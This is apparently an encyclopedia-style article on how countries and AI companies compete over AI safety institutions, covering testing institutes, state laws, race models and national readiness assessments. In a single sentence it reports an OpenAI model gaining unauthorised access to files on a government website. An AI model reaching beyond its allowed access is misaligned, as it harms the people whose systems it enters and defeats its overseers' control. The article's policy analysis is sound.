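# Competition among states and firms on the quality of AI safety institutions

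## What competing on safety institutions means

Competition on AI safety institutions is rivalry among countries, states or companies over who has the better arrangements for keeping artificial intelligence safe. It is a small part of a much larger rivalry, in which governments and AI companies mostly compete to build the most capable systems, to sell them first, or to spare developers legal obstacles. Proposals to turn some of that effort towards safety range from public rankings of countries to licences for private regulators that would compete for clients.

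The dangers in question come mainly from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. Political interest in these dangers was high in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, when OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models and governments met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. Interest then declined. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American, European and company rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how later summits focused on investment and adoption and how the American federal government opposed state laws on frontier AI. Interest grew again in 2026. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic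 to withhold models from UK agency*. A month later, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### What a safety institution does

A safety institution is a lasting body or rule that finds, limits or answers for the dangers of AI. A summit declaration or a company's test of a single model doesn't count because it isn't lasting. A rule, such as a legal duty to report accidents, counts even if it has no staff of its own. Most of what safety institutions do falls under six functions.

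Testing comes first because people have to find a danger before they can limit it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in November 2023, examines advanced models, often before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Government bodies of this kind are generally called AI safety institutes, whatever their official titles. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

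Other institutions set rules, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. CSIS compared nine American, European, international and company frameworks and found that they share a core: a developer writes a safety framework (a policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards), publishes it, assesses its models' risks and takes measures to reduce them. The European rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any current American state law.

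An audit checks whether a company does what its framework promises. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring independent audits of AI developers. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that no other American jurisdiction has such a requirement. Legislators in New York and California included outside evaluation in drafts of their frontier-AI laws but removed it from the final versions, in New York after fierce opposition.

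California's S.B. 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), requires developers to report incidents and protects employees who blow the whistle. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California and the European Code vary the deadline with the incident's severity.

Emergency response is harder to illustrate. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that Britain's October 2026 budget included £40 million to establish a National Agentic Security Unit, which would investigate and respond when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) go out of control. The unit is a funded plan, and nobody has yet seen how it performs in an emergency.

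The sixth function is to assign liability by settling who is responsible for harm and who pays for it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, comes closest to doing this. *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, a Transformer article supporting the bill, explained that the state's attorney general could sue companies that fail in their duties. This makes a company answerable to the state for breaking a rule, but does not by itself settle whether the developer owes compensation to an injured person.

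Few countries perform all six functions well, and a government may well have an office for a function without being able to perform it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them better prepared in institutions and organisation than in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

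### Three contests under one name

The phrase "the AI race" covers several different rivalries. Heather West, who leads the geotechnology practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO's Alex Kliment that the United States is winning the race for the most capable model, China is winning the race to get its models used around the world, and Europe is winning the race to regulate. Three contests matter for safety institutions, and they only partly match her list.

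One competition is to develop the most capable AI, as measured by benchmarks and market adoption. Some leaders think the winner will gain nearly everything. As Donald Trump put it, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

Jurisdictions also compete to have the lightest regulation, so as to attract or keep developers. The Trump administration has done this openly. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies consider a state's regulatory climate before granting it AI money, and an executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* quotes his speech with approval and criticises California and New York for moving towards more regulation. The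 main argument for light regulation comes from the contest for capability. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites work by the legal scholars Bradford, Li and Waxman on how advocates use competition over advanced technology to argue that regulation weakens competitiveness, and with it national security.

The contest for the best safety institutions has fewer entrants. Britain is the clearest example. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, went to the United Nations in September 2026 to argue that AISI should have a leading role in AI regulation and safety. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the AI minister promised that a new biosecurity laboratory would ensure Britain "leads the world in AI safety and security". Europe's lead in West's race to regulate is different because a region can have the clearest and most imitated rules without being the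 best at finding dangerous models.

The same government can enter all three contests at once. The Action Plan that attacked "onerous regulation" also called for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CAISI later signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Throughout this period, the administration continued to oppose state laws. A country can evidently have both light rules and a well-connected testing body, so its place in one contest does not reliably predict its place in another.

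### Two phrases from company law

The vocabulary for these contests comes from an American argument about where companies incorporate. States earn tax revenue from the firms that choose their law, and in 1974 William Cary, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote that competition for that revenue had become a "race for the bottom" in shareholder protection. Ralph Winter, then a law professor, replied in 1977, and later writers made him the champion of a "race to the top". Ahdieh (2009), in *Trapped in a Metaphor*, found that Winter's reply does not contain that phrase. Winter first used it in 1982, and by 1989 he would commit only to a "leisurely walk".

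Writers on AI have since adopted both phrases. The Transformer article applies "race to the bottom" to companies, which it expects to cut corners wherever nobody enforces the rules. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* applies it to American states, arguing that they have every reason to slash regulation to attract investment. Anthropic uses "race to the top" for the pressure that one company's safety practices put on its rivals, though *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that pressure to be safer does not ensure that everyone acts safely.

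In the strict sense, a race to the bottom is competition in which each party gains by weakening its standards below the others', and a race to the top is competition in which each gains by matching or exceeding the others' standards. Three states that pass strict laws one after another are therefore not in a race to the top if each loses by doing so, or if they are cooperating rather than competing.

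AI safety standards have recently risen in some US states and fallen in others, and rivalry between the states explains rather little of either change. California, New York and Illinois did the opposite of what The Stanford Review predicted. Dunne says their laws appear to be deliberately coordinated, with California contributing transparency, New York incident reports and an oversight office, and Illinois the audit. If so, these states were building on one another's laws more than competing. Colorado, Utah and Texas narrowed or rolled back AI legislation, which Dunne attributes to the threat of losing federal funds.

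### Who competes, and for what

The competitors are countries, states within a federation, and companies. A country controls its own borders and can close its market. A state within a federation shares a market with its neighbours, and the national government may override it. A company can change its practices in weeks, but it answers to investors and can lose customers to a less careful rival.

They also compete for different prizes. The most concrete is market access, including the trust that wins contracts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain's national accreditation service to certify firms that test and vouch for AI systems, partly because the certificate would help those firms sell to government and private buyers. Governments also often mention investment. HM Treasury claims that its security spending gives investors confidence to build in Britain, which may be true, but a finance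 ministry would be expected to make that claim. There is slightly more evidence on the testing and assurance industry itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the cluster of organisations around AISI and the Bletchley summit at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. The British government's figure of nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 is a forecast that depends on "the right interventions".

Skilled people want interesting work as well as good pay, and AISI has recruited leading technical staff into government on lower salaries than the private sector offers. Prestige is harder to measure, but politicians clearly value it, and Burnham's hope of making Britain an "honest broker" between other nations depends on it.

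Influence over other people's rules may be worth more than any of these, because a party whose standard spreads need not adapt to anyone else's. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists shaping global policymaking among its aims. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. In June 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, published a draft bill that would turn the approach of California, New York and Illinois into federal law.

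The last prize is fewer accidents at home. It is the only one that doesn't depend on recognition from others, since a hospital that avoids an attack benefits whether or not anyone abroad admires the institution that prevented it. Governments also seem more willing to fund safety institutions for this reason. Britain announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026, after months of security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

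### Quality, strictness and budget

In a contest over the best safety institutions, quality means how well an institution performs its function: whether testers find the dangers that are there, whether an audit changes what the company does, and whether an incident report reaches somebody who can act on it. Strictness, which is what a rule demands on paper, and budget, which is what a government spends, are convenient but misleading measures of quality.

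California's S.B. 1047 was stricter than anything that later became law in the state. It would have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers, and it required the means to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so it never took effect, while the milder S.B. 53 is in force. Strict laws that pass can still fail if they are weakly enforced. In labour law, Davies and Vadlamannati found that developing countries compete by enforcing their laws weakly rather than by changing them, which a comparison of legal texts would miss.

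Regulations can be strict in different ways. The EU's AI Act reaches further than the American state laws, but Dunne observes that it lets a manufacturer declare its own product compliant, while the draft US federal bill would require an independent assessment. Which regime is stricter depends on whether one counts the number of duties or the rigor of the checks, and which is better depends on how developers respond. It will be some time before that is known for Europe because, as West remarked, the EU has not finished implementing the Act.

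Funding is also a misleading measure of an institution's quality, because it does not guarantee access to models. AISI is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Business Standard, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, Anthropic did not provide its Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. This reason was unrelated to the institute's skill or funding.

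AISI lost only part of its access to models and regained it after 17 days. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The episode still exposed AISI's lack of a legal right to access models. The extra £120 million can pay for more testers, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could give them that right. An institute with less money but a legal right of access might find more problems.

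Quality in this sense takes money and political effort, and the government or company that provides them gets only part of the benefit. When British testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it, users in every country are safer, including those whose governments spent nothing. A government or company that considers only its own interest will therefore tend to build less than the world needs, unless investment, influence or some other reward makes up the difference. To encourage quality, that reward also has to go to the institution that works better, which may not be the one with the stricter written rules or the larger budget.

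## When competition raises standards and when it lowers them

Competition can push a state towards better safety institutions or away from them, depending on what the state gains and loses by being stricter than its rivals. A small game with two states makes this precise, but it is only an illustration. Its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured the real values.

### A game with two states

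Each state chooses a strong or a weak institution without knowing what the other will choose. A strong institution leaves its state worse off by c, through spending, delay and political effort. If only one state chooses a weak institution, its developers move faster, so it gains a lead g and its rival loses the same amount. Each weak institution also causes expected harm h to both states, since a dangerous model can do damage far from the country that failed to test it.

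Observers, such as investors, trading partners or other governments, give a reward r to any state they judge to be strong. They recognise a strong state with probability q and mistake a weak state for a strong one with probability f. Cosmetic compliance, which means showing the signs of meeting a standard without the conduct it requires, raises f. The table gives one state's expected payoff for each pair of choices.

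| | Rival is strong | Rival is weak |
|---|---|---|
| State is strong | qr − c | qr − c − g − h |
| State is weak | fr + g − h | fr − 2h |

Suppose the rival is strong. By switching from weak to strong, a state adds (q − f)r to its expected reward and spares itself the harm h, but it pays c and gives up the lead g. If the rival is weak, the switch brings the same extra reward and spares the same harm, and it costs c plus the g that the state now loses to its rival. Strength therefore pays, whatever the rival does, when

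(q − f)r + h > c + g

A simple race to the bottom occurs when c = 2, g = 3 and h = 2, with no reward. The left side is 2 and the right side is 5, so both states choose weak institutions and each gets −4. Each would have got −2 if both had chosen strong ones. Neither state can reach that outcome alone, because a state that is strong while its rival is weak gets −7, and the rival gets 1.

The dilemma exists only for a certain range of dangers. Two states with strong institutions do better than two with weak ones when 2h exceeds c, but a state builds a strong institution on its own only when h exceeds c + g. With these costs, the states need outside help when h is between 1 and 5. Above 5, fear of an accident at home is enough to make each state build a strong institution. In these terms, the claim that rivalry with China forces the United States to deregulate is a claim that g is very large.

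Now suppose observers pay r = 8, with q = 0.8 and f = 0.1. The left side rises to 7.6, which exceeds 5, so both states choose strong institutions and each gets 4.4. If observers are easier to fool, so that f = 0.5, the left side is 4.4, which is below 5, and both states go back to weak institutions. Each then collects an average of 4 in unearned rewards. The observers spend almost two thirds of what they would have paid two strong states and get no safety in return.

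A larger reward can make up for observers' poor judgement. The reward must exceed about 4.3 when f = 0.1 and 10 when f = 0.5. But if observers can't tell strong from weak at all, q equals f and no reward is large enough.

The result also changes if only the top-ranked state is rewarded. Suppose observers give a single prize of 8 to the state they judge strong, and toss a coin if both look strong. Against a strong rival, the extra reward for strength falls from 5.6 to 3.36, because the rival often wins the prize. A state is still better off being strong, but only slightly (5.36 compared with 5). If the prize is 7, it is better off being strong against a weak rival (6.66) but not against a strong one (4.94). The likely outcome is one strong state and one weak one, whereas giving 7 to every state judged strong would have led both to become strong. With ten strong contenders, the extra reward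 for strength under the original prize would shrink to about 0.7.

A single prize for first place costs less than rewarding every state that meets a set standard. Where quality is a matter of degree, it also gives the leaders a reason to keep improving after they meet that standard. It gives little incentive to a state with no hope of coming first.

### Models of the AI race

The two states in this game choose once and know how large the danger is. Economists and AI researchers have built models of the AI race that change these assumptions.

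*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precaution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that its AI works safely. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The term e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

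If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero when μ is at least en. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, or how much they mind losing to each other, and μ is how much skill matters relative to recklessness. With full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they take full precautions and the probability falls to zero. A larger μ also lowers the probability.

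Information about capability raises the risk. With the same two teams at full enmity, the risk rises from one half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, and it is also two thirds if everyone's capability is public. A team has reason to cut its precautions if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and can see a rival close behind.

Armstrong's result is partly an argument against transparency, but it concerns only information about capability. Nobody in the model observes or rewards precaution. The teams also can't respond to one another once the race has begun, and this assumption matters a great deal. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change their speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits begins when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge,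 and can grow as the gap widens. Hiding capability then makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Frontier developers release models repeatedly and watch one another closely, so their model seems closer to present conditions, though Armstrong's would better fit a final race for a decisive lead.

Fudenberg and Koh also find a middle range of hazard that has no counterpart in the two-state game. Both firms race when the hazard is low, and the leader slows down when it is high. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, so the same two firms facing the same hazard could do either, depending on what each expects of the other. In that range, a common standard might help even without a reward, by changing those expectations.

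In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) find that whether regulation helps depends on the length of the race. In their model, developers earn a modest benefit each round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that ignores safety saves the cost of precautions and moves faster by a factor s, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. A regulator may also catch it, and it then earns nothing that round. Over time, developers copy whichever behaviour earns more.

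In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. Two rivals share the prize if both are safe or both are unsafe, but unsafe rivals reach it s times as fast and have only a 1 − p chance of keeping it. Universal safety is therefore better for the developers as a group when p exceeds 1 − 1/s. An unsafe developer does better still against a safe one, because it takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when p exceeds the higher threshold of 1 − 1/(3s).

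With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would all gain from safety but end up being reckless, so regulation helps. Below 33%, regulation makes them worse off. When more than two developers race, the middle range widens and the range where they are careful without regulation disappears.

In a long race, by contrast, the benefits of each round matter more than the distant prize. Safe behaviour then tends to spread on its own, and where the risk is low, developers can be too cautious. Han and colleagues conclude that policy in those cases should encourage speed, and that less monitoring would raise welfare.

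The conclusion needs care because "welfare" here means the developers' average payoff. A supplementary analysis spreads the setback among the racers but still leaves out harm to people outside the race. A 30% chance of losing its own winnings may be a reasonable gamble for a company, but the same calculation doesn't justify a 30% chance of a disaster for the public. The point about timing carries over better to public policy. A rule that suits a long race may fail in a short one, and a government can't be sure which it is in.

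In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a version of such a race in pairs. Unsafe development moved players 1.5 steps per round instead of 1, but added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted in advance that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that cautious people would play more safely, but the data supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had already done so or when they were behind. These findings need replication, and the board of an AI company may behave differently from strangers playing a short game. The findings are consistent with *Are we Doomed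 to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two states in which the leader may pause from a position of strength while the laggard is tempted to cut corners.

The strongest objection to competition over safety institutions is that it could succeed and still leave the AI race too fast. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In the model, the labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A common limit on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, would cut the probability only to 53.6%.

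Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six American companies accepted safety controls and audits. Because the accord doesn't limit speed, each lab in the model gains as much from hurrying as it did before. If one lab slows down, it achieves little, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that half of ordinary safety learning accumulates with time and needs no dedicated computing power, an assumption that favours delay over effort. If good institutions could make safety research much more productive, the gap between better audits and a slower race would be smaller.

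### When jurisdictions compete for residents and capital

An older literature on competition between governments is more optimistic. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) began with the problem that people have no reason to reveal how much they value a public good if they can enjoy it while others pay. He argued that local government partly solves this problem because people can move. A family that wants good schools picks a town that spends on them, another household picks a town with a golf course, and their choices reveal what each is willing to pay for.

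Tiebout acknowledged that his model rests on strong assumptions. People move freely, know what every community offers, have many communities to choose from, and don't depend on a local job. Towns have an ideal size and try to reach it. Above all, the services of one community neither help nor harm its neighbours. AI safety is far from meeting that last condition, because its benefits and dangers cross borders. There are also few states with frontier developers to choose from.

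Oates and Schwab's *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* extended the reasoning in 1988 to places that compete for industry. In the paper's model, local officials set a tax on capital and an environmental standard, knowing that more capital raises local wages. If the residents are all workers with similar interests, majority voting leads to the right result, which is no tax on capital and a standard at which the value residents place on slightly cleaner air equals what it costs them. They don't accept too much pollution in exchange for higher wages, because the same people breathe the air and earn the wages.

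The result no longer holds if residents' interests differ or if the government taxes capital. A government that depends on that tax has an extra reason to attract factories, and a lax standard can help attract them. In the two-state game, the comparable case would be one where harm doesn't cross borders and neither state can gain a lead at the other's expense. Each state would then build a strong institution exactly when h exceeded c, which is the right rule.

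The chapter *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* rejects the race to the bottom as a general argument for national minimum standards, but accepts the argument that harm crosses state lines. For AI, the argument from cross-border harm is probably stronger, because it holds even if no developer moves to escape a rule.

Millimet (2014), in *Environmental Federalism*, complained that models of competition between jurisdictions pointed both ways and that the debate relied mainly on anecdote and intuition. More recent evidence favours the view that competition lowers standards, at least in enforcement. Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of American states' enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution, and found that states responded more to pressure from laxer competitors than to the example of stricter ones, as the theory of a race to the bottom predicts. All the states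 were enforcing the same federal rules, so a shared legal text evidently doesn't prevent this kind of competition.

### Who was right about Delaware

Company law has long been a test case for whether competition raises or lowers standards, and William Cary and Ralph Winter disagreed about the result. When Cary wrote in 1974, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange had incorporated in Delaware. Managers decide where a company incorporates, and Delaware wants the incorporation fees, so Cary expected it to write laws that favour managers over shareholders. Winter replied that investors would notice and pay less for shares in a company under bad law. The company would then pay more to raise capital, and a buyer could take it over and replace its managers. Ahdieh summarises this view as holding that state law gives shareholders precisely what they want.

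If Winter was right, Delaware companies should be worth more than similar companies elsewhere. Robert Daines's *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) found that they were. Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) found the premium only among small firms, and only until 1996. In support of Cary, Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2003 that states with more laws protecting managers from takeovers were better at keeping local companies.

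Both sides assumed that the states were competing, and that assumption may be the weakest part of the argument. Most public companies incorporated outside Delaware remain incorporated in the state where they have their headquarters, and hardly any other state tries to attract the rest. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, which takes over large issues or threatens to. A state may keep its standards up because it fears a higher authority rather than a competitor. The record therefore does not support Cary's worst fears, but it gives little reason to believe in a race to the top.

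Winter's mechanism also depends on shareholders bearing the cost of bad company law and being able to sell their shares. Most people whom an AI accident could hurt have nothing comparable to sell. Business customers come closest to the shareholders' position. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build on a provider's AI and bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. These companies will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. But harm to outsiders gives them no reason to pay more unless a fine or a lawsuit makes them bear the cost.

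### Could strict rules pay for themselves?

Michael Porter, a business scholar at Harvard, proposed in 1991 that strict environmental rules might not impose a net cost on firms. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), he and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules prompt innovations that can more than cover the cost of complying. A company forced to cut its waste, for example, may discover that it had been throwing away valuable material. If this is right, a country with strict rules gives its own firms an advantage.

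Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected the same year that firms don't usually need a regulator to show them profitable innovations. Later researchers separated the weak Porter hypothesis, that regulation stimulates innovation, from the strong one, that it leaves firms better off overall. The evidence supports the weak version fairly well and the strong version much less. When Paul Lanoie and colleagues (2011) studied about 4,200 facilities in seven industrial countries, they found that innovation recovered only part of the cost of regulation.

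No comparable body of evidence exists for AI rules. A developer may well learn something useful from a compulsory test, or find a flaw before its customers do. But even if strong institutions were free, states might not choose them. In the two-state game, when c is zero, h is still 2 and g is still 3, so both states choose weakness. Without a reward, they would choose strength only if it brought a net profit of more than 1. The effect described by the Porter hypothesis can make a race to the top easier to start, but in this example states stay weak mostly because they fear losing a lead.

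### What a mechanism has to do

The most direct remedy is to shrink that lead. In Gan's model, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in risk between racing and coordination, or 44% if racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The contest would disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately, but in practice labs publish late and only in part, and their findings also reach foreign rivals. A less drastic remedy is for a large market to admit only products that meet its standards. This rewards compliance with sales and removes part of what a lax competitor would gain. The same reasoning underlies the California and Brussels effects, in which California's and the EU's rules spread beyond their borders.

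Where the lead remains, a reward for safety has to be large relative to it and arrive in time. In Han and colleagues' short race, the final prize is far larger than the annual benefits, so modest annual benefits may do little to steer developers. A grant paid to a government over ten years may matter a good deal to a country with no frontier developer, but very little to one that expects its companies to win within two years.

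Observers also have to distinguish a working institution from an impressive-looking one. How to measure quality is a separate problem, but solving it would help, because cutting f from 0.5 to 0.1 in the game reduces the necessary reward by more than half. Observers need a reason to look carefully, too. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, AI developers and regulators who may cut corners themselves. Enforcement costs a regulator money, but its funding depends only on people using AI, so it always does better by not enforcing, however harsh the penalties for developers.

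Alalawi and colleagues find two solutions. Governments can reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, which works if the AI is not too risky for its users. Alternatively, users can refuse to trust AI overseen by a regulator with a bad record, which works if enforcement is not too expensive. Both solutions depend on information about regulators' past performance.

Any mechanism must keep weaker competitors in the contest, because the temptation to cut corners seems greatest for those who fall behind. This is a reason to pay every state that reaches a standard, perhaps with a bonus for the best, rather than offer a single prize. The standard must also cover whatever creates the danger. If Gan is right about speed, countries could compete hard over audit quality and still reduce the risk by much less than they expect.

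Finally, a reward has an effect only to the extent that a state would lose it by letting its safety institutions become weak. When a finance ministry claims that its safety spending attracts investors, r should include only those who would have stayed away without that spending, not those who would have come anyway for cheap electricity or a large market.

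## Measuring and ranking national safety institutions

Publishing a ranking is one of the easiest ways to make states compete. A university, think tank or international organisation chooses indicators, scores each country on them and ranks the countries by total score. The publisher needs no power over the countries, because other people apply the pressure. Officials may dislike ranking below a neighbour, investors may avoid a country near the bottom, and voters may ask a minister to explain a fall. In the two-state game, a good ranking would help observers tell a strong institution from a weak one, and the resulting praise or embarrassment would be part of the reward.

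The choice of indicators can determine which country ranks first. Counting binding laws favours the European Union, counting research papers favours the United States and China, and counting published strategies favours any government with good drafters. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) points out that some countries have strong strategy documents but weak enforcement.

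### Twenty-four countries, graded but unranked

The most detailed attempt to measure these institutions is the 24-country assessment that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh published in November 2026. They led the work for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a Chinese government conference. Zeng heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge. The contributors included staff of Alibaba, Huawei and the British Standards Institution, but the writing group came from institutions in Beijing. Other governments may distrust grades from a team based in one of the countries assessed, even if the work is careful.

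The researchers examined 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones. They divided readiness into six dimensions, the dimensions into 22 indicators and the indicators into 130 checkable facts, such as whether a law requires companies to report incidents. They recorded a yes or no for each fact, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. The answers place a country in one of five tiers on each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The researchers describe the arrangements of a country in tier S or A as relatively stable.

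The table gives the share of assessments in those two tiers and how many countries reached them on each dimension's strongest and weakest indicators.

| Dimension | Share in tier S or A | Strongest indicator | Weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting standards (16) | Government's own resources and capacity (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Monitoring risks (16) | Registering AI systems and detecting anomalies (6) |
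| Cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Sharing warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and safety commitments (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controlling deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Responsibility for AI agents (8) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

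The criteria probably explain part of the gap between the rows. A country can reach tier A for setting standards by adopting international AI standards word for word, joining the relevant international committee and publishing a work plan. Tier A for controlling deployment requires, among other things, that an authority has actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country whose regulator has had no cause to do so can't reach it. Sixteen countries reached tier A for setting standards and five for controlling deployment, which also fits the view that governments write rules more readily than they enforce them.

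Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh ask readers not to treat the results as a ranking. They don't combine the tiers into a score for each country, and their main chart lists countries by income group and then alphabetically. They explain that governments differ in how much they publish, and that failing to find a document doesn't prove that a country lacks the arrangement. These are good reasons, but a journalist could still count the S and A grades in the chart and quickly produce a league table.

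### Grading one indicator

Incident reporting is a good example of what documents can prove. The researchers look for six facts:

1. The country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents.
2. A law or formal rule requires people to report them.
3. Reporting covers near misses.
4. Formal arrangements exist for passing the information to other institutions or the public.
5. The authorities have published records of specific incidents since 2024.
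6. Officials have responded to incidents that public databases list for that country.

A government reaches tier B by opening a web form for reports, and stays there if it then passes a law requiring developers to use the form. Publishing a record of a single incident raises it to tier A. It reaches tier S once it adds an agreement to share reports between agencies and a clause in the law about near misses. A small office could do all of this within a year if one incident occurred.

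The six facts don't cover how many incidents companies failed to report, how long the agency took to act, or whether the developer fixed the problem. The criteria can also make a country look worse than it is. A regulator that handles a hundred reports in confidence stays in tier B. A country where nothing has gone wrong has no incident to publish, so it can't reach tier A however good its system is. General cybersecurity rules don't count unless they mention AI, even though a hospital might well use them to report an attack by an AI agent.

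Only six of the 24 countries reached tier S or A, even though the bar is low. The other 18 could not show all three of a channel, a legal duty and one published case.

### Counting provisions and counting force

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the legal force of AI governance in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It covers their laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and records every relevant provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Where a full search found nothing, it records the absence as a finding.

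Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions cover at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and two of those (one European, one South Korean) apply to the company that built the model. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

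Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty to report incidents needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a penalty. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, only three state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two of these are European, and the third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts. Half of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and several others use a channel designed for another field. South Korea's general AI law, for example, has no reporting channel, so the only route is through voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Channels from other fields keep their original triggers, so an AI failure that leaks no data and interrupts no service may not prompt a report.

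These results would produce very different rankings depending on what one counted. Japan, Kenya and the European Union each have some general AI document covering all four areas, so a ranking by coverage would put them together. But neither Japan nor Kenya has binding law in any of the areas, so a ranking by legal force would put both well below the EU.

Judging institutions by their legal force can also mislead. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU scores well partly because they drew their categories from EU law. They recorded the powers each body holds on paper but did not check whether it has the staff to use them.

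### An index that does rank countries

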